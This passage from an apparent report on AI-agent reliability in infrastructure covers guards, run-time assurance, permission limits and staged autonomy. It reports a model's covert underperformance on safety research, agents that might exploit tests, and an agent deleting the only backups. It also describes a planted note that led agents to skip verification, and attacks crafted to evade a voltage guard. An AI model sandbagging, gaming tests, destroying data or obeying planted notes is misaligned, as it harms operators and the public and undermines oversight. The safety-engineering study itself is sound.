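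Their example comes from self-driving tests in California between December 2017 and November 2019. Waymo's cars left autonomous mode 224 times and Zoox's 58 times, but Zoox's rate per mile was about seven times as high. Waymo's rate also seemed to fall over the two years, but the trend was indistinguishable from no change once the researchers accounted for the uneven spread of the events. Similarly, if a supplier reports 20 agent failures this year and ten next year, its agent may have become more reliable or may have been used half as much.

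Both agendas call for standard categories of failure with grades of severity, tests that repeat tasks and vary the conditions, and new checks after each change to a model or its tools. They also want agents to recover from errors and stop when a task is beyond their abilities, and they warn against assuming that several agents fail independently. They differ most on incident reports. Rabanser and colleagues propose a shared database, modelled on aviation's, that records the cause and severity of each failure. Pan and colleagues think such a database would help find similar cases but could not be used to estimate failure rates unless it also recorded how much the agents were used.

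Pan and colleagues also look ahead to agents that modify themselves. They would treat every change such an agent keeps as a repair, and compare the agent's failures before and after the change. A higher task score wouldn't be enough, because the agent might have learned to exploit the test or lost an older skill.

### General methods or targeted work

Rabanser and colleagues leave open whether general methods, such as reinforcement learning and more computation at run time, will improve every dimension of reliability, or whether each dimension will need its own painstaking work. They think reliability will remain a barrier unless developers work on it separately.

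Results from *cua-speedrun* (2026) favour the general view. GPT-6 Astra attempted 50 OSWorld tasks five times each. It passed 87.2% of them on an average attempt and 88.0% at least once, so its results hardly varied between runs. In April, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues had reported that an agent built on GPT-5 passed about 78% of OSWorld tasks at least once in ten attempts but only about 36% on all ten. The tests used different software and selections of tasks, and passing all ten attempts is harder than passing all five, but this probably doesn't explain the whole change. GPT-6 Astra was running at a low reasoning setting, so its consistency did not come from long computation at run time.

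That consistency does not yet extend to every model or every kind of task. *Bank-World* (2026) gave models 25 banking tasks and eight attempts at each. A Claude Opus model passed six tasks on all eight attempts, Grok passed one and Gemini none, although it completed 19 at least once.

Some dimensions of reliability have also improved more than others. Rabanser and colleagues suspect that developers deliberately trained for the two that improved most, calibration and safety, but developers don't publish enough about their methods to confirm this. GPT-6 Astra's consistency is hard to interpret for the same reason, since OpenAI may have trained for it directly. More computation at run time seems to help somewhat. Models that reason at length before answering were generally more reliable than those that don't, though their reliability rose less than their accuracy. Reinforcement learning can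 also do harm, as when it increased GPT-6 Astra's covert underperformance on safety research.

On this evidence, general progress may well make agents more consistent, but there is much less sign that it will teach them when to stop and ask. A controlled experiment could test whether training for reliability directly helps. A developer would train two copies of one model with the same data and computation, rewarding one for average success and the other for succeeding every time and for handing over when unsure. If both reached the same accuracy and the second failed no more predictably than the first, the targeted training would add little.

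## Can a system meet the bar when its agent does not?

Research may not bring agents to five nines soon, but engineers have long built dependable systems from less dependable parts. Suppose an agent proposes an unsafe action once in 100 demands, and a guard (a separate device or program that can block the agent) misses one in 1,000 of those proposals. The system then fails once in 100,000 demands, which is five nines, two from the agent and three from the guard.

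This calculation holds only if the guard fails independently of the agent and someone can write a rule for the danger that the guard can check. Suppose 5% of the agent's unsafe proposals come from a broken sensor that the guard also reads, or involve a danger that no rule covers. The guard lets all of those through, and the system fails about once in 2,000 demands, or 3.3 nines. To reach even four nines, the guard's independent data and written rules would have to cover about 99.1% of the agent's unsafe proposals.

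### Shutting the plant down

One kind of guard monitors the plant rather than the agent's commands. A safety instrumented system has its own sensors, logic, and valves or switches. If a vessel gets too hot, for example, the system closes the valve that supplies the heating fluid, whatever the ordinary controls are doing. The valve must close before the rising temperature can cause an accident.

Engineers keep protection equipment separate from the controls so that one fault can't disable both. According to *GURU* (2026), which proposes guards for teams of agents, operating experience in nuclear plants shows that the main common-cause concern with digital controls is a software fault present in every copy. The established defence is to use different designs. An agent should therefore share no software with the shutdown system and have no way to change that system's limits.

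A shutdown system works with any agent, however bad, but it stops production each time it acts. It also needs a safe state to move to. A furnace is safe when it is turned off, but turning off a power grid causes the blackout that the system was meant to prevent.

### Run-time assurance

Run-time assurance replaces a dangerous command and keeps the equipment running. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a monitor that reads the state of the equipment and the main controller's next command. If the command is safe, it goes through unchanged. Otherwise, a switching rule hands control to a backup controller simple enough for engineers to verify. Engineers call this the Simplex architecture. Other versions adjust the command just enough to make it safe.

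The switching rule must act early enough for the monitor to keep the equipment in states from which the backup controller can still avoid an accident. For example, a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour has not hit anything yet, but braking can no longer prevent the crash.

The US Air Force uses this design to stop fighter jets from hitting the ground. In May 2016, a student pilot passed out while turning an F-16 at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The monitor detected the coming collision, and the system levelled the wings and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014.

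Air Combat Command reports that the system made 1,670 automatic recoveries during testing without a failure. By the rule of three, that supports a reliability of about 2.7 nines, or 99.8%. This is far below aviation's target for catastrophic failures, but the system only has to work on the rare occasions when the pilot has already failed.

A newer filter blends the pilot's commands with those of a backup controller. In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026), it completed all 14 test points on a modified F-16, including some in which the pilot tried to break the safety limits. Because a person was flying, the result shows that the filter works but provides little evidence about AI pilots.

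The design suits AI because the guard's verification doesn't depend on how the main controller works. An owner can install a new model without verifying the guard again, but may have to repeat all the tests of the agent itself. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes the aim as limiting what a learned controller may do rather than fully verifying it.

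Hobbs and colleagues warn that the guarantees fail if the equipment behaves very differently from the model used to design the guard. They also say that run-time assurance can't replace some confidence in the main controller. In infrastructure, a good backup can also be hard to find. A waterworks could return to its conventional pump controller, but in a severe storm a grid may have no simple setting that keeps everyone's power on.

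### Checking commands against a model of the plant

A guard can also calculate what a command would do before releasing it. In *TwinGridShield*, Rafy (2026) built such a guard for a power-grid agent that can change a generator's output, open a line, disconnect some customers or do nothing. The guard calculates the power flows resulting from each command and blocks any command that would overload a line, split the network or break another listed limit.

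Rafy proves that no released command can break those limits. The proof assumes that every command goes through the guard, that the equipment executes only released commands, and that the model predicts the result exactly.

In simulated attacks on a 14-node network, a random generator stood in for a manipulated language model and proposed 421 unsafe actions in 500 trials. The guard released none of them, while a filter that looked for suspicious wording released 210. Rafy used the same network model to run the guard and to decide which actions were unsafe, so the perfect score shows only that the software follows its rules. When the lines' actual capacity was 20% below the value in the network model, the guard accepted 30% of unsafe actions, and at that rate it would add only half a nine of reliability.

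Xia (*Agreement Is Not Assurance*, 2026) tested what happens when false data misleads both the agent and the guard. In a simulated local grid with 26 solar installations, an agent asked to let some of them export more power, which can push the voltage above its permitted limit. An attacker falsified the installations' reports so that the voltage looked lower than it was. Xia compared several guards on 1,654 requests, all deliberately close to the limit.

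| Guard | Unsafe requests approved under attack | Safe requests rejected without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the agent's data | 95% | 3% |
| Uses the agent's data and asks the same source again | 94% | 3% |
| Uses the agent's data with a 1% safety margin | 22% | 100% |
| Uses four independent meters | 3.2% | 21% |
| Uses four independent meters and a small trial change | 3.1% | 22% |

If an agent made an unsafe request once in 100 demands, the system under attack would fail about once in 105 demands with the guard in the top row and about once in 3,200 with the guard in the bottom row.

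The independent guard reads four smart meters where the voltage should rise most, adds the predicted rise to each reading and checks each total against the limit. When Xia instead added the same readings to the grid's general voltage estimate, the false data outweighed them. With both guards set equally strict, the one using that estimate approved 32% of unsafe requests, compared with 8% for the one that checked the meters directly.

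Attackers who knew the guard's design falsified the output of the solar installations, which made the predicted rise too small, and got 87% of unsafe requests through. Xia then had the guard calculate the rise from the operator's own settings, after which the best attack found in the search got 20% through.

Mistakes in the grid's records were also hard to catch. When the records listed a solar installation on the wrong one of the grid's three phases, the guard that used independent meters and a trial change still approved 12% of unsafe requests. The meters were less independent than they seemed, because the phase each meter measures is listed in the same records.

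Xia also tested three Claude models as the agent, giving them access to the meters. With no guard, they caused no violations in 174 unsafe requests under attack, because they usually checked the meters without being told to. A planted note saying verification was unnecessary led to three violations, and wrong phase records led to five more. An enforced guard would have cut those eight violations to one.

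### Limiting permissions and the rate of action

Some safeguards do not need a model of the plant. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026) describes agents that repair Microsoft's Azure network. Each agent can work only on certain devices or in certain data centres, and software limits how often it acts and how many devices it can change at once. Before a repair, the system works out which customers a mistake would affect and whether enough spare equipment remains. Repairs that could do too much damage go to a person.

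Rate limits are especially useful against shared failures. If 20 copies of an agent would all make the same mistake in a storm, a limit of one substation at a time could reduce the loss from 20 substations to one. This works only if someone notices the first mistake before the next agent acts.

These limits have to be in software that the agent can't change. Pan and colleagues advise owners to specify an agent's work as carefully as a junior operator's, but to restrict its access as if it were an untrusted program.

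### Trying an action first, and undoing it afterwards

A simulator can show knock-on effects that a list of rules leaves out. *SENTINEL-RL* (2026), a design for a cybersecurity agent, tries each response in a simulated copy of the network before using it on the real one. This could reveal that isolating an infected machine would also disconnect the only server that lets other machines find each other. But the simulated copy can differ from the real network.

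Xia's guard reduces this problem by applying a quarter or half of the requested change to the real grid and comparing the voltage with the prediction. Even a partial trial carries some risk. When the Claude models chose their own trial changes, they pushed the voltage over the limit in 7 of 1,027 episodes.

If the owner can reverse an action, a mistake does less damage. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that repair cloud software in reversible stages. The system saves the current state, runs up to 20 commands and then measures how serious the fault is. If the fault is worse, software restores the saved state and the agent tries something else. The system blocks commands that it can't reverse, or replaces them with ones it can, such as moving a file to backup storage instead of deleting it.

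Using GPT-4o, an older model, the system solved nine of 13 repair problems when it could undo failed repairs and retry. It solved three when it could retry but not undo, and two when it had only one attempt. Failed repairs often left the software harder to fix.

The guarantee covers the state before and after each attempt, but not what happens in between. In one example, the severity score rises from 15 to 30 before the undo brings it back to 15. Website users might tolerate a few bad minutes, but a few minutes of overload might destroy a transformer. An owner could follow *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) in separating actions that have a well-tested way to undo them from those with lasting side effects, and let the agent take only the reversible ones on its own.

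### What guards cost

Every guard blocks some safe actions, and a person who has to review many false alarms may start approving actions out of habit. A false alarm can also do harm directly, because the blocked action may have been needed to prevent a blackout.

Xia's guard rejected 22% of safe requests because every request was within 1% of the limit. It would reject almost no safe requests further from the limit. Engineers can also reduce unnecessary interventions by letting the backup controller share information with the main one, as *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes. But each connection between the controllers gives them another way to fail together.

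Hazards that nobody wrote down are harder to deal with. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) gives the example of a database agent that has to free disk space. It finds a folder of backups labelled "active", misunderstands the label and deletes the only usable copies. The agent has permission to run the command, and no rule forbids it.

He and Yu's solution is a panel of AI models that judges each proposed change in context. In their tests, a single model approved 18.5% of unsafe changes and the panel approved 0.3%, with a typical delay of about 1.5 to 4 seconds. They were testing their own system, and the figures leave out ambiguous changes, the cases where an owner might need the panel most.

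Rafy's guard has gaps of this kind too, since it doesn't check voltage, stability or cascading failures. When no trusted program can calculate the answer, *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* recommends checking the format and range of the output. That would catch an impossible valve setting but not a harmful one within the allowed range.

Harm can also build up through actions that are each permitted. Safety filters for cars usually check for immediate dangers such as collisions. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that a command can pass this check and still make the rest of the journey impossible. At a waterworks, a rule might let an agent draw 1% of a reservoir's capacity each hour. After two days at that rate, nearly half would be gone, perhaps leaving too little to fight a fire. The owner could add a daily limit, but only if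 they anticipated the problem.

### Widening permissions in stages

Owners can expand an agent's permissions in stages. Malik describes five levels at Azure. Agents start by giving advice, then act with approval, then act alone with a person reviewing the results later. At the fourth level, they handle approved kinds of incident without people, and at the fifth they can also revise their own procedures. Those revisions would make earlier test results much less useful, because the agent would no longer be the one that was tested.

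Agents gain authority after performing well for a minimum period on measures such as success rate, unnecessary repairs and how often people overrule them. If failures in one category of incident become too common, the system automatically reduces the agent's authority for that category. A general rise in failures can return every agent to only giving advice.

Malik reports that the agents resolve over 90% of well-understood incidents without help, that fewer than 5% of cases involve an unnecessary repair, and that none of those repairs affected customers. This is encouraging evidence from a live network, but it is the company's own account and omits incident counts and the thresholds for promotion. Another operator therefore couldn't copy the scheme or calculate how many nines of reliability it supports.

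There is less evidence from elsewhere. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) examines 22 systems that use language models to run online services. Fourteen give advice, six investigate without changing anything, and only two, one of which is *STRATUS*, can make changes. Neither of those two has a controlled comparison from live service that measures both recoveries and harm. Zhao and colleagues found such a comparison only for an older system that predicts faults and takes a narrow set of preventive actions.

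A guard could greatly reduce the time needed to justify promoting an agent. At 100 actions a day, showing five nines for the whole system would take about eight years without a failure. If the guard supplies three of those nines, the agent needs to show only two, which takes 300 actions without a failure, or three days. To show its three nines, the guard must block all of 3,000 deliberately unsafe test proposals, which have to resemble the agent's real mistakes. This calculation also assumes that the guard and the agent fail independently, which testing them separately can't show.

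A rise in blocked proposals would also give early warning that an owner should withdraw permissions. Suppose an update raises the accident rate tenfold, to one in 10,000 actions. An agent taking 100 actions a day would then have its first accident after 100 days on average. If the update also made the guard block two proposals a day instead of the usual one, the owner would probably notice within two weeks. Counting blocked proposals wouldn't reveal dangers that the guard misses, so owners also need to learn from each other's accidents.

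Pan and colleagues want registries to publish how many systems are in service and how many hours they work or tool calls they make, so that people can turn incident reports into failure rates. Reports would be even more useful if they included which guard failed or which rule was missing, because other owners could then fix the same gap.

Researchers also need to work out how long a trial period should be for rare kinds of work, and how much of an agent's record should still count after an update. They need to test withdrawing an agent's authority too, because reducing it achieves little if nobody can take over the agent's work.

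### Emerging standards

Aviation already has a standard for run-time assurance, *ASTM F3269-21* (2021), which describes how a certified aircraft can use software that has not met the usual assurance requirements. Its examples include ground-collision avoidance and a machine-learning autopilot. ASTM International's *Standard Guide for Exercising a Contextual Framework for Increasingly Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2026) adds a common vocabulary for developers' early discussions with regulators.

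A standard for developing the machine-learning components themselves is taking longer. Its joint committee was formed in 2019. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation on the work, gave a target publication date of June 2026, but in November 2026 *GURU* still described the standard as in development.

*GURU* also reports that the US nuclear regulator expects physics-based models in roles that matter for safety. A general-purpose language model probably couldn't obtain a safety integrity level under the draft of IEC 61508 discussed earlier. An owner who needs certification soon would therefore do better to keep the language model out of the safety function and certify the guard.

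### Does the agent's own reliability still matter?

If a guard can supply three nines, improving the agent may seem less important. The F-16 system works regardless of why a pilot is flying towards the ground, just as a voltage guard works regardless of why an agent requests more solar power. Engineers can verify a small guard once, while the models behind the agent change every few months.

The opposing view is that nobody can constrain open-ended work this way, because a task like "restore service after the storm" has no complete list of forbidden outcomes. The deleted backups support this view, since the command itself looked normal and the harm came from what the folder contained.

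Which view is right depends mainly on how the agent can do harm. Many of the worst accidents in a plant involve a few measurable quantities, such as pressure, voltage and water level. An agent can plan freely and still be safe in these respects if all its commands go through a narrow interface that enforces limits on those quantities. There are no such limits for detecting a misleading report to an operator or a badly postponed repair, so reporting and scheduling repairs still require a reliable agent or an attentive person.

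Even with a good guard, the agent's error rate affects the system's reliability, as it did in the pressure-vessel example. If the agent made ten times as many unsafe proposals, the system would lose one nine.

In Xia's last experiment, two Claude models used the guard as a tool in at least 93% of episodes even when it was optional. Making it compulsory did not reduce their violations, nearly all of which came from actions that the guard had wrongly approved. A simple script that never used the guard caused 72 violations in 164 unsafe requests. When the guard became compulsory, the script caused no violations, but it also released no solar power.
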